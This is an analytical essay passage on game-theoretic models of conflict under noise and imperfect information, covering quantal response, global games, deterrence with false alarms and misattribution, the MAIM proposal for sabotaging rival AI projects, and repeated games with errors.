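The feedback arises only in games where striking becomes more attractive as the opponent becomes more likely to strike. In Chicken, where c and d are both negative, an agent becomes more cautious instead. With c = −2 and d = −8, each agent strikes about 24 percent of the time in the symmetric equilibrium at λ = 3 and about 26 percent at λ = 1.9, with no collapse between those two values of λ.

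Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, worked out which kind of game a territorial dispute produces. In their model, either side may seize more of a contested territory, and a side that has not done so can then concede or fight. When conflict costs little and moving first brings a large advantage, fear of the other side drives aggression. When conflict is very costly, aggression comes from a lack of fear, because each side expects the other to give way. In that case a higher cost of war can make conflict more likely, since it encourages challenges. But Baliga and Sjöström note that this depends on the victim's chance to concede. If a surprise attack led automatically to war, as it does in the standoff game, high costs and mutual fear could go together.

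Almost four decades before QRE, Schelling asked whether mutual fear alone could push rational players into war, and his answer was more cautious than his burglar story suggests.

Schelling first tried listing the suspicions one by one, starting with the chance that the opponent wants to attack, then the chance that the opponent thinks you want to, and so on without end. He rejected this method because each term is a separate guess, unconnected to the others, so the length of the list depends only on how many guesses a player has the stamina to make.

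Schelling then gave each side a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking by mistake. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. In the notation of the standoff game, c and d are both 0.5, and the tolerated error rate is 50 percent. If each side attacks by mistake 20 percent of the time, each side's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.64, but neither has a reason to attack on purpose. If one side's error rate is 80 percent, the other attacks to forestall it, and the error-prone side, expecting this, attacks too. Fixed errors therefore do not multiply: "The likelihood of attack either is confined to the exogenous likelihoods, or becomes certainty." Letting the two sides move in turn many times did not change this result.

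One of his cases shows how the ability to surprise an opponent can harm the side that has it. Suppose one side attacks by mistake 60 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The more reliable side would gain by attacking first, and its opponent knows this, so both attack and get 0. If the reliable side visibly gave up its ability to surprise its opponent, so that attacking first was worth 0 to it instead of 0.5, it would prefer to hold, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.08 even though its opponent was still unreliable.

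A spiral appears only when fear changes the probability of an attack. Schelling's example is a householder who shoots from nervousness. The burglar sees the nervousness and becomes more likely to shoot, which makes the householder more nervous still. Schelling doubted that a single rational player would behave like this, but he found two ways rational decisions could have the same effect. A committee whose members have different thresholds becomes more likely to vote for an attack as the danger grows, especially if attendance is random. A government that fears surprise may also set its warning system to react to weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely and gives the opponent a reason to do the same.

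The same distinction applies to software. A launch script with a fixed bug fits Schelling's all-or-nothing case, because its error rate matters only if it exceeds the opponent's limit. An agent that picks actions at random, with odds based on their expected payoffs, behaves like the nervous householder. A reliable agent can do the same if its operators lower its threshold for striking whenever the threat estimate rises, because their adjustments then drive the spiral.

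### Can the noise explain anything at all?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that QRE in its general form is so flexible that no evidence could contradict it. For any behaviour in any game of this type, some pattern of disturbances will reproduce it. Suppose that holding is worth 2 more than striking, and that a disturbance adds 4 to the apparent value of striking nine times in ten and subtracts 36 the tenth time. The disturbance averages zero, but the agent strikes 90 percent of the time.

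Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work almost always assumes disturbances that are independent and identically distributed across actions. The disturbances then favor neither action systematically, so a player chooses the better action more than half the time. In the standoff with c = 2 and d = 8, striking is the worse action when the other side strikes less than 20 percent of the time and the better action when it strikes more often than that. If both agents strike at the same rate, the rate must therefore be below 20 percent or above 50 percent. Observing both agents strike 30 percent of the time would refute every version of QRE with this assumption, whatever the value of λ.

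The reply is convincing for people choosing between neutrally labelled options, but more doubtful for software. An agent trained on war games in which the players always fight might overrate striking whatever the payoffs, which is the kind of lopsided disturbance the assumption rules out. Goeree and colleagues also warn that a precision that fits one experiment may not fit another with different subjects and payments. An estimate of λ from one model on one task is therefore a weak guide to other models or tasks, and so is any collapse point calculated from it.

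### A little private doubt about the stakes

Agents can also be uncertain about the payoffs. In what economists call a global game, each player observes the payoffs with a small private error and knows that the other does too. Even a tiny error of this kind can determine whether the players go to war.

Suppose both sides know that d is 8, while c varies from one situation to another and is occasionally negative, which makes a surprise attack profitable in itself. Each agent sees c with a small, independent error. An agent that sees a clearly negative c strikes. If an agent sees a value just above zero, the other agent's reading is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is roughly an even chance that the other will strike. At those odds, holding is worthwhile only if c is at least as large as d, so the agent strikes too. Striking is then also the better choice for an agent that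 sees a slightly higher value, and the same reasoning applies to successively higher readings up to 8.

If the true value of c is 2, both agents strike, even though each knows c almost exactly and both would prefer peace. Holding would be better for either agent if the other's chance of striking were below 20 percent. Smaller errors do not help, because an agent at the borderline between holding and striking always thinks there is about an even chance that the other will strike. As the errors approach zero, the agents remain at peace only if c exceeds d.

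Vanishing trembles give a very different result. Selten's agents may lapse, but both know exactly which game they are playing, so each can count on the other to hold except for rare lapses. Mutual holding and mutual striking both pass his test whenever c and d are positive. Peace in a standoff with c = 2 and d = 8 therefore survives very rare lapses but not very slight disagreements about the stakes. The grid agents, with c = 50 and d = 20, would stay at peace under either test.

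The global-game argument requires agents to reason through many steps. If each agent's reading is within 0.1 of the truth, two readings can differ by at most 0.2, so each step raises the striking threshold by less than 0.2. Getting from 0 to 2 takes more than ten steps, and with errors a tenth as large it takes more than a hundred. A program that carried out only three steps of this reasoning would hold. Agents could still reach the outcome the argument predicts by adjusting to each other over many encounters, but a single encounter between agents that reason only a few steps may well be safer than the theory predicts.

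*Correlated Quantal Responses and Equilibrium Selection* (Ui, 2001) combines global games and QRE in one model. Each player's payoffs receive random disturbances that only that player sees, and the two players' disturbances may be correlated. Ui derived a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium, which holds if the disturbances are large, as in QRE with low precision, or small but highly correlated, as in a global game. For a standoff with c = 2 and d = 8, independent disturbances meet the condition once their standard deviation exceeds about 2.8. With a correlation of 0.99, a standard deviation of 0.2 is enough. Just above either threshold, the agents strike at least 97 percent of the time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the peaceful equilibrium can disappear with much smaller independent disturbances, as the logit example shows.

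High correlation between the two agents' payoff disturbances makes peace harder to sustain, whereas fully shared execution errors let a properly working agent hold safely. An agent experiences a payoff disturbance before it acts and can draw inferences from it about the other side. If its own payoffs have shifted towards striking, it infers that the other's probably have too. Running the same model on both sides could therefore remove one motive for a first strike and create another. If the disturbances were perfectly shared, each side would again know the other's payoffs, and peace would again be a possible equilibrium.

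### When more weapons make peace harder to keep

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, used this approach to address a puzzle about deterrence. Scholars generally credit nuclear weapons with helping to prevent direct war between the superpowers, but many also blame the spread of semi-automatic rifles for prolonging civil wars in Africa. If weapons deter fighting, more of them should reduce it in both cases.

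In their model, two groups decide in each period whether to stay peaceful or attack, and the first attack ends the peace for good. The value of lasting peace minus the value of a surprise attack is c, and the value of fighting from the start minus the value of being caught by surprise is d. If both groups know the value of peace exactly, peace is possible whenever c is not negative, whatever d is. But if each group makes a small private error in judging that value, peace survives only when c exceeds d.

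More weapons make war worse for everyone. That lowers the value of a surprise attack, so c rises. But the extra weapons may hurt the victim of a surprise attack even more, and then d rises too. If d rises faster than c, peace becomes harder to keep.

A numerical version of their model shows how the effect can reverse. Lasting peace is worth 12 to each side, and the winner of a war gets a prize worth 10. Surprise multiplies the attacker's effective weapons by 1.5 and the victim's by 0.5. Each side's chance of winning the prize is its share of the effective weapons. A side suffers 20 in damage if its opponent has more than 100 effective weapons, and none otherwise.

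| Weapons on each side | c | d | Tolerated error rate | Does peace survive private doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 64% | yes |
| 80 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 17% | no |
| 250 | 24.5 | 2.5 | 91% | yes |

With 80 weapons on each side, only a surprise attack is devastating, so being caught by surprise is much worse than fighting from the start. With 250, even a surprised victim can strike back with 125 effective weapons, so attacking first no longer avoids the damage. Chassang and Padro i Miquel also find, more generally, that very destructive weapons make peace most secure, while weapons of intermediate power can undermine it. Attack code that works well only until the other side reacts would belong in the middle row.

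Unequal strength can also help preserve peace. When the two sides differ, the condition for peace is that the product of their c values exceeds the product of their d values. If both sides have c = 6 and d = 8, peace fails, because 36 is less than 64. Suppose one side then becomes much stronger. It is more tempted to attack, so its c falls to 3, but it has less to fear from a surprise attack, so its d falls to 2. The weaker side has more to lose by attacking, so its c rises to 10, and striking first would save it less, so its d falls to 4. The products are now 30 and 8, and peace survives. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to keep the stronger side's c above zero.

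The same logic changes the case for outside intervention. If both sides know the value of peace exactly, a promise to stop any war after a delay makes peace harder to keep, because it shortens the punishment for attacking. When each side has private doubts about that value, the promise also limits what the victim of a surprise attack can lose, so it is most useful in wars where the victim's position keeps getting worse. A human operator who could halt both agents ten minutes into an exchange would have both effects, and whether this made an attack less likely would depend on how much of the damage came after that point.

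For simplicity, the model takes weapon stocks as given and rules out negotiation. Its two motivating examples differ in many ways besides the weapons, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not test it.

### Estimates from real crises

Political scientists have fitted quantal response models to the records of interstate crises. In *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict* (1999), Curtis Signorino argued that ordinary logit regression could mislead when each government's choice depended on what it expected the other to do. In simulations where he knew the true answers, logit could give badly wrong estimates. He proposed using the game itself as the statistical model, with both governments choosing noisily and allowing for each other's noise. When he applied this method to a game-theoretic model of war by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, he found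 at best modest support for their model.

In an invented crisis, the attacker and the defender both have λ = 1. The attacker gains 10 if the defender gives in and loses 10 if the defender resists. The defender's resolve is how much it prefers resisting to giving in.

| Defender's resolve | Chance that it resists | Attacker's expected payoff from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 88% | −7.6 |
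| 6 | 99.8% | −10.0 |

If refraining is worth 0, the payoff in the last column is also the log odds of an attack. Raising resolve from −2 to 2 lowers the log odds by 15.2, but raising it from 2 to 6 lowers them by only 2.3. In an ordinary logit with a linear term for resolve, both changes would have the same effect.

In a 2007 paper, *In Defense of Comparative Statics*, Clifford Carrubba, Amy Yuen and Christopher Zorn objected that this did not require a new kind of estimator. A researcher could work out from the theory which way each variable should push behaviour, then test that prediction with ordinary logit or probit. In their comparisons, this approach did almost as well as Signorino's method. The invented crisis also fits their argument, because more resolve always means fewer attacks, and ordinary logit would find that. But locating a collapse point requires knowing the size of the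 effect at particular values as well as its direction.

Neither approach measures how often governments make mistakes. Only the product of λ and the payoffs can be estimated from the data, so a careful government with little at stake looks the same as a careless one with a lot at stake. An attack that the model treats as noise may also have been a sound decision for reasons missing from the data. Crisis records can support the claim that states respond to one another's likely behaviour, but they cannot provide an error rate for the standoff game.

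### Vulnerable forces and the temptation to automate

The theories in this section treat precision and the stakes as separate quantities, but in practice the two may change together. Horowitz and his colleagues argued in 2019 that states unsure of surviving a first strike are the most tempted to automate, and Horowitz (2026) develops this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Such states may accept a less reliable system in return for speed or endurance. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted than the United States, where officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into core nuclear functions.

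When a state's forces are vulnerable, d is high, and the state's weak retaliation lowers its opponent's c. When c is 2, the agents need a precision of at least 3.30 to stay at peace if d is 80, but only 1.38 if d is 3. If Horowitz is right, states will be most willing to deploy error-prone automation in the standoffs where it can do the most harm.

AI could also create the vulnerability. Horowitz describes drones that track mobile missile launchers and undersea sensors that follow submarines through narrow passages. A state that believed its opponent had such a system might fear for its forces and automate its response. He doubts that AI will make forces this vulnerable soon, because a launcher may move before a missile arrives and submarines remain hard to follow in the open ocean. But a state that wrongly believed its forces were exposed would feel the same pressure to automate.

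Automation may also make deterrence more stable. Militaries want reliable weapons and test them heavily, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Faster detection could give officials more time to check a warning. Uncrewed submarines that stayed at sea for months might make a small arsenal harder to destroy. If that raised c from 2 to 6 and lowered d from 8 to 4 for both sides, the tolerated error rate would rise from 20 to 60 percent and the collapse point would disappear. These gains might outweigh a modest increase in errors.

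Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people overestimate a new technology and are slow to question its output. Later they may trust it too little and miss false warnings that it could have caught. Their expectations come to match its performance only with experience.

His argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges hardly any evidence exists yet on how militaries will integrate AI into their nuclear systems. One remedy he considers is an agreement to keep people in control of nuclear launch decisions, but the states least confident in their ability to retaliate may be the least willing to sign it.

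## False alarms, missed attacks and the wrong culprit in a single encounter

A threat to retaliate is only useful if the defender can tell when someone has attacked. Suppose its warning system catches every attack but gives a false alarm 2 percent of the time when there is no attack. If the threat deters all attacks, every alarm is false, and the defender should ignore them. But if the defender ignores alarms, an attacker that works this out will attack, and then the defender has reason to act on alarms again.

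The economist Kyle Bagwell proved a general version of this puzzle in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995). In his games, one player moves first and the other sees the move through slight noise, so any move can produce any signal. If the second player is sure what the first will do, it has no reason to use the signal, because it can attribute any surprise to noise, so the first player gains nothing from being watched. Bagwell concluded that if neither player randomises, the equilibria are the same as if both had moved at once.

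A potential attacker benefits from being seen not to attack, because the defender then leaves it alone. If nobody could see what it did, and attacking were its better choice whatever the defender did, the only equilibrium would be war. Taken literally, Bagwell's result means that an error rate of one signal in a million could end a peace that perfect observation would have secured.

Van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depended on excluding randomised choices. They proved that Bagwell's games always have a mixed equilibrium, in which players may randomise, whose outcome is close to the noiseless one when the noise is small. War is still an equilibrium, but so is a peace with occasional attacks.

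### Deterrence with false alarms

The basic deterrence game of Acemoglu and Wolitzky shows how such a peace works. An attacker moves first, and the defender then holds or retaliates. Each cell lists the attacker's payoff first.

| | Defender holds | Defender retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker refrains | 1, 1 | −z, g |
| Attacker attacks | x, −l | 0, 0 |

Here x is greater than 1, z and l are positive, and g is less than 1. Attacking therefore gives the attacker a higher payoff than refraining, whatever the defender does, while the defender prefers to retaliate only if there was an attack. The threat to retaliate is credible by assumption, so only the defender's information can undermine deterrence. An attack always sets off the alarm, but the alarm also sounds with probability π when there is no attack.

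Let p be the probability of an attack and r the probability that the defender retaliates after an alarm. By holding after an alarm, the defender loses l if the attack is real and gains 1−g if it is not. These balance when pl = (1−p)π(1−g), which gives

p* = π(1−g)/(l + π(1−g)).

An attacker that attacks gets x(1−r) on average. If it refrains, it gets 1 − πr(1+z), because retaliation after a false alarm turns its payoff of 1 into −z. These are equal when

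r* = (x−1)/(x − π(1+z)).

If π(1+z) < 1, these two probabilities form the only equilibrium. With g = 0, l = 1, x = 2, z = 1 and π = 2 percent, p* is about 2 percent and r* about 51 percent. The alarm sounds about 4 percent of the time, half of those alarms are real, and the defender responds to about half of real and false alarms alike.

| False-alarm rate π | Attack rate p* | Retaliation after an alarm r* | Retaliation without an attack |
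|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.1% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 51.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 55.6% | 5.1% |
| 30% | 23.1% | 71.4% | 16.5% |

More false alarms lead to more attacks and more retaliation. When false alarms are common, an alarm is weaker evidence of an attack, so the defender retaliates only if real attacks are common too. The attacker also gains less by refraining, since it may suffer retaliation anyway, so the defender has to retaliate more often to make attacking no better than refraining.

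As the error rate π approaches zero, so does the attack rate. The retaliation rate approaches only 50 percent, although a defender with perfect information would always retaliate. Always retaliating is never an equilibrium when there are false alarms, however rare, because it would stop all attacks and so make every alarm false. A tiny error rate therefore halves the retaliation rate but barely increases attacks. An outsider who saw a defender retaliate after only half its alarms might wrongly conclude that deterrence had failed.

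Permanent war is not an equilibrium of this game because the alarm sounds after every attack. If the attacker refrained, the alarm would usually stay silent, and the defender would know that no attack had occurred. If the system also missed 2 percent of attacks, a defender that was certain of an attack would treat silence as a missed detection and strike anyway. War would then be an equilibrium, as Bagwell found. The peaceful equilibrium would also remain, with attacks 2 percent of the time and retaliation after 52 percent of alarms.

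Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. Raising the attacker's prize x from 2 to 4 leaves the attack rate at 2 percent and raises the retaliation rate to 76 percent. Raising the defender's loss l from 1 to 4 cuts the attack rate to 0.5 percent and leaves the retaliation rate unchanged. The political scientist George Tsebelis used this logic in 1989 to argue that heavier fines would reduce police effort and leave crime unchanged. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that the argument assumes the police respond without limit to the smallest change in crime. In a more realistic version, a heavier fine would reduce both police effort and crime.

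### Hiding behind a more aggressive attacker

The defender may also know that it has been attacked but blame the wrong party. Baliga and colleagues give examples of this error from cyber conflict, along with false alarms and missed attacks. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. Iran failed to detect Stuxnet, the worm that damaged its centrifuges for more than a year, and blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by its own people. In 1998 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into American military networks. American investigators first attributed the intrusions to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to originate.

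In the model, at most one of several attackers gets an opportunity to strike. Each attacker privately knows its gain from an attack, measured as a fraction of what it would lose from retaliation. The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1−y by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates against a suspect only if it puts the probability of guilt above 1−y.

Attacker i strikes if its gain exceeds a cutoff:

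cutoff for i = Σ [P(s | i attacks) − P(s | no attack)] × r(i, s),

where the sum runs over every kind of alarm s and r(i, s) is the probability that the defender retaliates against i after that alarm. The cutoff is the amount by which attacking raises i's chance of suffering retaliation. If there is only one kind of alarm, an attack sets it off 70 percent of the time, it sounds 5 percent of the time without one, and the defender retaliates after 80 percent of alarms, then the cutoff is 0.65 × 0.8, or 0.52. False alarms lower it for the same reason that peacetime accidents weaken an automated threat.

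One aggressive attacker emboldens the others. Suppose one kind of alarm points to agent C. It follows 60 percent of C's attacks but also 20 percent of A's, and there are no false alarms. If A and C attack equally often, C is responsible for 75 percent of these alarms, and a defender that requires 60 percent certainty retaliates against C. If A triples its attacks, C is responsible for only half of the alarms, and the defender no longer retaliates. C can then attack more safely, even though its own behavior and the warning system haven't changed.

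This feedback stays limited, whereas mutual fear in the standoff game can keep growing. The defender's suspicion depends mainly on how often the attackers strike relative to one another. If A and C both doubled their attacks, each would remain at least as suspect as before and face just as much retaliation. Baliga and his colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium, so one attacker's aggression raises everyone's attack rate without moving the system to a different equilibrium.

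An attacker can also deliberately imitate another. American authorities said that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, the most attractive parties to imitate are aggressive and easy to detect and identify, because a defender that sees their usual traces is most confident that they are responsible and could therefore be most easily fooled.

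### When better detection makes attacks more likely

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in this model, because each alarm becomes more convincing and attacking raises the attacker's chance of retaliation by more. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender correctly identifies the culprits, or if detection improves without affecting identification.

But detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if their source is hard to identify. In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who is guilty. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Israel attacks on 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia on 50 percent. Iran then starts to detect the attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. It can no longer be confident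 that an apparently Saudi attack is Saudi, so it stops retaliating for those. Saudi Arabia then attacks more often, which makes Iran less sure that apparently Israeli attacks are Israeli. In the new equilibrium, Iran never retaliates, and the other two countries attack whenever they can.

Missing an attack can weaken deterrence less than detecting it and blaming the wrong party. If the defender misses A's attacks, A becomes bolder. If the defender often mistakes A's attacks for C's, A still becomes bolder, but the defender also grows reluctant to retaliate when C really attacks, so C becomes bolder too. A monitoring program that guessed the culprit behind every anomaly might therefore weaken deterrence more than one that reported less.

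Information that is better in every respect can still lead to more attacks. In an example with a single attacker, an alarm sounds after 75 percent of attacks and 25 percent of the time when there is no attack. The attacker strikes on a quarter of its opportunities. The defender then discovers a snippet of code that proves guilt but appears in only a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the snippet now seems more likely to be false, so the defender is less willing to retaliate when one sounds. The attack rate rises to a third, at which point an alarm without the snippet again justifies retaliation.

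All these results assume that attackers know how good the defender's detection is. A secret improvement in detection can only help the defender, because it cannot make anyone more willing to attack.

### What to promise in advance

The defender's difficulty in all these examples is that it decides whether to retaliate after the alarm, when it can no longer prevent the attack. A military doctrine or a program fixed in advance could remove that choice. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, with the numbers used above, the defender's average payoff in equilibrium is 0.96. If it could bind itself to retaliate after every alarm, it would deter all attacks and get 0.98. Binding itself to retaliate after slightly more than 51 percent of alarms would still deter all attacks and raise its payoff to 0.99.

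Automation makes such a promise easier to keep. But if the promise deters every attack, every retaliation hits an innocent party. The program would still retaliate on about 1 percent of all occasions, and its designers would know in advance that each retaliation would be a mistake.

Baliga and his colleagues find that a defender that can commit in advance to how it will respond faces fewer attacks from every attacker, and that for each attacker there is at least one signal after which it should retaliate at least as readily as it would without commitment. This does not justify retaliating more readily after every signal. In their example, a weak alarm is equally common with and without an attack, while a strong one is three times as common after an attack. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either alarm, and the attacker strikes at every opportunity. With the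 best commitment, the defender ignores the weak alarm and retaliates 75 percent of the time after the strong one. The attacker then strikes at only half its opportunities, which makes the weak alarm even more likely to be false.

A proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory looks risky, because the location of a server is weak evidence of who used it. The model also suggests directing the promise at the adversaries most likely to change their behaviour. The most aggressive adversary may be a poor target if it would attack anyway.

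In the model, adding a more destructive form of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, though the calculation leaves out costs such as making nuclear threats seem normal. Adding a milder option may weaken deterrence, because the defender will be tempted to use it whenever it is unsure who attacked. The defender might do better to promise not to use the milder weapon.

A defender may advertise its ability to retaliate for reasons other than preventing attacks. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, found some equilibria in which a defender's noisy signals about its capability deter an attacker, and another in which the defender gains by luring the attacker into attacking more.

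### How much evidence to require

A defender that demands stronger evidence raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. When several parties vote on whether to retaliate, the number of votes required sets the balance between these two errors. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studied this for a hypothetical coalition of four states that jointly own their means of retaliation.

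Suppose each coalition member votes to retaliate with 75 percent probability after a real attack and 10 percent probability without one, and members err independently. An attacker gains B if the coalition does nothing and loses C if it retaliates. If R is the probability that the coalition retaliates after an attack, the attacker is deterred when R is at least B/(B+C).

| Votes required | Retaliation after an attack | Retaliation without an attack | Largest gain deterred, as a multiple of C |
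|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 34.4% | 255 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 5.2% | 18.7 |
| 3 | 73.8% | 0.37% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 31.6% | 0.01% | 0.46 |

Requiring all members to agree before retaliating almost eliminates mistaken retaliation, but it no longer deters an attacker that would gain half as much from the attack as it would lose to retaliation. Letting any one member trigger retaliation makes retaliation for a real attack nearly certain, but it also causes mistaken retaliation about one time in three.

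Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes across 14 sets of error rates. Equal votes performed best on average at telling attacks from false alarms, and giving one member the whole decision performed worst. Unequal weights did better when they favoured the members with the best information, but worse when they favoured the wrong ones. With equal votes, the best threshold was usually two of four, which Aambø calls majority rule even though it is only half.

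That recommendation depends on the scoring method, which subtracts the false-retaliation rate from the true-retaliation rate and so gives them equal weight. But occasions without an attack are normally far more common than attacks. If only one in a hundred alerts involved a real attack, and a missed attack were as bad as a mistaken retaliation, requiring three votes would produce the fewest errors. The case for three would be stronger if a mistaken retaliation could start a nuclear war. But requiring two might be better if more certain retaliation deterred enough attacks, an effect this scoring method does not measure.

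The assumption of independent errors is a bigger problem, and Aambø acknowledges that it is unlikely to hold in practice. Suppose half of each member's false alarms come from a data feed that misleads all four at once. Each member still errs 10 percent of the time, but with three votes required, the rate of mistaken retaliation rises from 0.37 percent to about 5 percent. Requiring all four votes barely lowers that rate.

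### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Misread evidence is also the main difficulty with a recent proposal for deterrence between states that develop AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would refrain from seeking sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

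The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the threat is preventive, since the rival acts on evidence of a dangerous project without waiting for an attack. This is still close to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, with the racing state as the attacker and the saboteur as the defender. It raises the same puzzle, because if the threat deterred every dangerous project, every sign of one would be a false alarm.

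The stakes change which error matters most. Suppose a successful race is worth 10 to the winner and −99 to its rival, while a race that ends in sabotage is worth 0 to both. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each. Needless sabotage is worth −1 to its victim and 0 to the saboteur. The rival should sabotage if it sees more than a 1 percent chance that the other state is racing. If harmless projects look dangerous 20 percent of the time, a state races only about 0.2 percent of the time. But its rival sabotages after 94 percent of alarms, so a state that is not racing has a project destroyed about 19 percent of the time. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 2 percent reduces that figure to about 1.8 percent. With these payoffs, most of the benefit of better information would come from sparing harmless projects.

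Missed projects create a different danger by making it more attractive to race. If the prize is worth 10 and restraint about 1, a state will race once monitoring misses more than about one project in ten, even if its rival sabotages after every alarm. The rival may then start to sabotage without waiting for evidence. These payoffs are invented, but with any such numbers, a larger prize lowers the miss rate at which deterrence fails.

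Hendrycks and colleagues recognised that states could misread one another. They argued for transparency, inspections and an escalation ladder clear enough that a rival would not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a wider attack. They also wanted states to be able to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", so that nobody would attack a data centre that only ran consumer services.

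In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could make this distinction accurately and in time. In his example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and American officials mistake this for a push towards superintelligence. Officials could also miss advances that come from new algorithms that need fewer chips. He cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised many American officials and developers in January 2025 because it had cost much less to develop than comparable American models. Progress may also be too quick, or spread across too many laboratories, for spies to follow. Spying could itself raise tensions, since the access that reveals a rival's progress can also be used to steal its methods.

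Other critics have similar concerns. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the proposal's red lines are unclear and cannot be monitored. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence benefits because nuclear attacks are easy to see and trace. An essay from the Modern War Institute questions whether great powers would recognise when a rival was about to reach superintelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think visibility is probably high while leading models need many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change and that the regime is stable only while visibility stays high.

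Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. In their view, states would be tempted to sabotage one another even without it, and agreed rules would make that less chaotic. They proposed a specific red line against letting AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They also argued that a red line need not be precise, since American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons seem to work without a precise threshold.

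The comparison with an unmanaged race is fair, so the question is whether MAIM would reduce misreading or merely give states more reason to act on it. Inspections would plausibly reduce misreading, but vague red lines might increase it, particularly if the same data centre could run autonomous research one week and serve customers the next. In the calculation above, a state that can lose 99 by waiting acts on a 1 percent suspicion, so small ambiguities matter much more than they do when a defender can safely wait.

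Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a state whether or not it can tell who was responsible. That is true of the general threat of sabotage, but less true of their suggestion that early, limited sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. Iran spent more than a year blaming Stuxnet's effects on other causes. A laboratory that mistook sabotage for a software bug would fix the bug and carry on, and one that blamed the wrong country might retaliate against that country.

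If the result about milder weapons carries over, the escalation ladder has a weakness too. Starting with covert interference makes sense because it does less damage when the evidence is wrong. But if a racing state expects its rival to stay on the lowest rung whenever there is doubt, it has less to fear from racing and more reason to create doubt. A ladder would deter better if each rung were tied to evidence that the racing state could not easily obscure, and the two sides would need the inspections first to get that evidence.

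States may also reach the top of the ladder sooner than its designers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect leading AI projects to become harder to sabotage as their security improves, perhaps with AI systems fixing their software flaws. If covert interference and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A state might then fire on a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training its most advanced system there, and risk nuclear escalation. They think an uncontrolled race would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and they could not determine which of the two would be more dangerous.

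## Repeated encounters: how long one mistake lasts

Rivals that probe each other's networks meet many times, and a mistaken strike in one round can set off retaliation in later ones. The share of time they spend in conflict depends on how often mistakes happen and how long the fighting lasts after each one. Agents that err once in 1,000 rounds of peace and then fight for 500 rounds spend a third of their time in conflict, while agents that err ten times as often but make peace after three rounds spend about 3 percent.

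The usual model of such a rivalry is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent gets 3 if both hold, 1 if both strike, 5 if it strikes while the other holds, and 0 if it holds while the other strikes. In the notation of the standoff game, c is −2 and d is 1, so an agent does better by striking unless that brings retaliation later. The model suits small strikes that both sides survive, such as disruptive cyberattacks, better than it suits nuclear war.

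### Tit-for-tat with errors

An agent that plays tit-for-tat holds in the first round and then copies the other's last move. This strategy did best in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which the programs made no mistakes. Two such agents, A and B, can be in four states:

| This round (A, B) | Next round, if neither errs |
|---|---|
| hold, hold | hold, hold |
| strike, hold | hold, strike |
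| hold, strike | strike, hold |
| strike, strike | strike, strike |

The middle two rows form a feud in which the agents take turns striking. Without errors, a pair that is at peace, in a feud or in mutual striking would stay that way forever.

Suppose each agent does the opposite of what it intends with a small probability ε. One error by either agent turns peace into a feud, so the pair leaves peace with a probability of about 2ε per round. In a feud, an error by the agent whose turn it is to strike restores peace, and an error by the other agent leads to mutual striking, each with a probability of about ε. One error by either agent turns mutual striking back into a feud.

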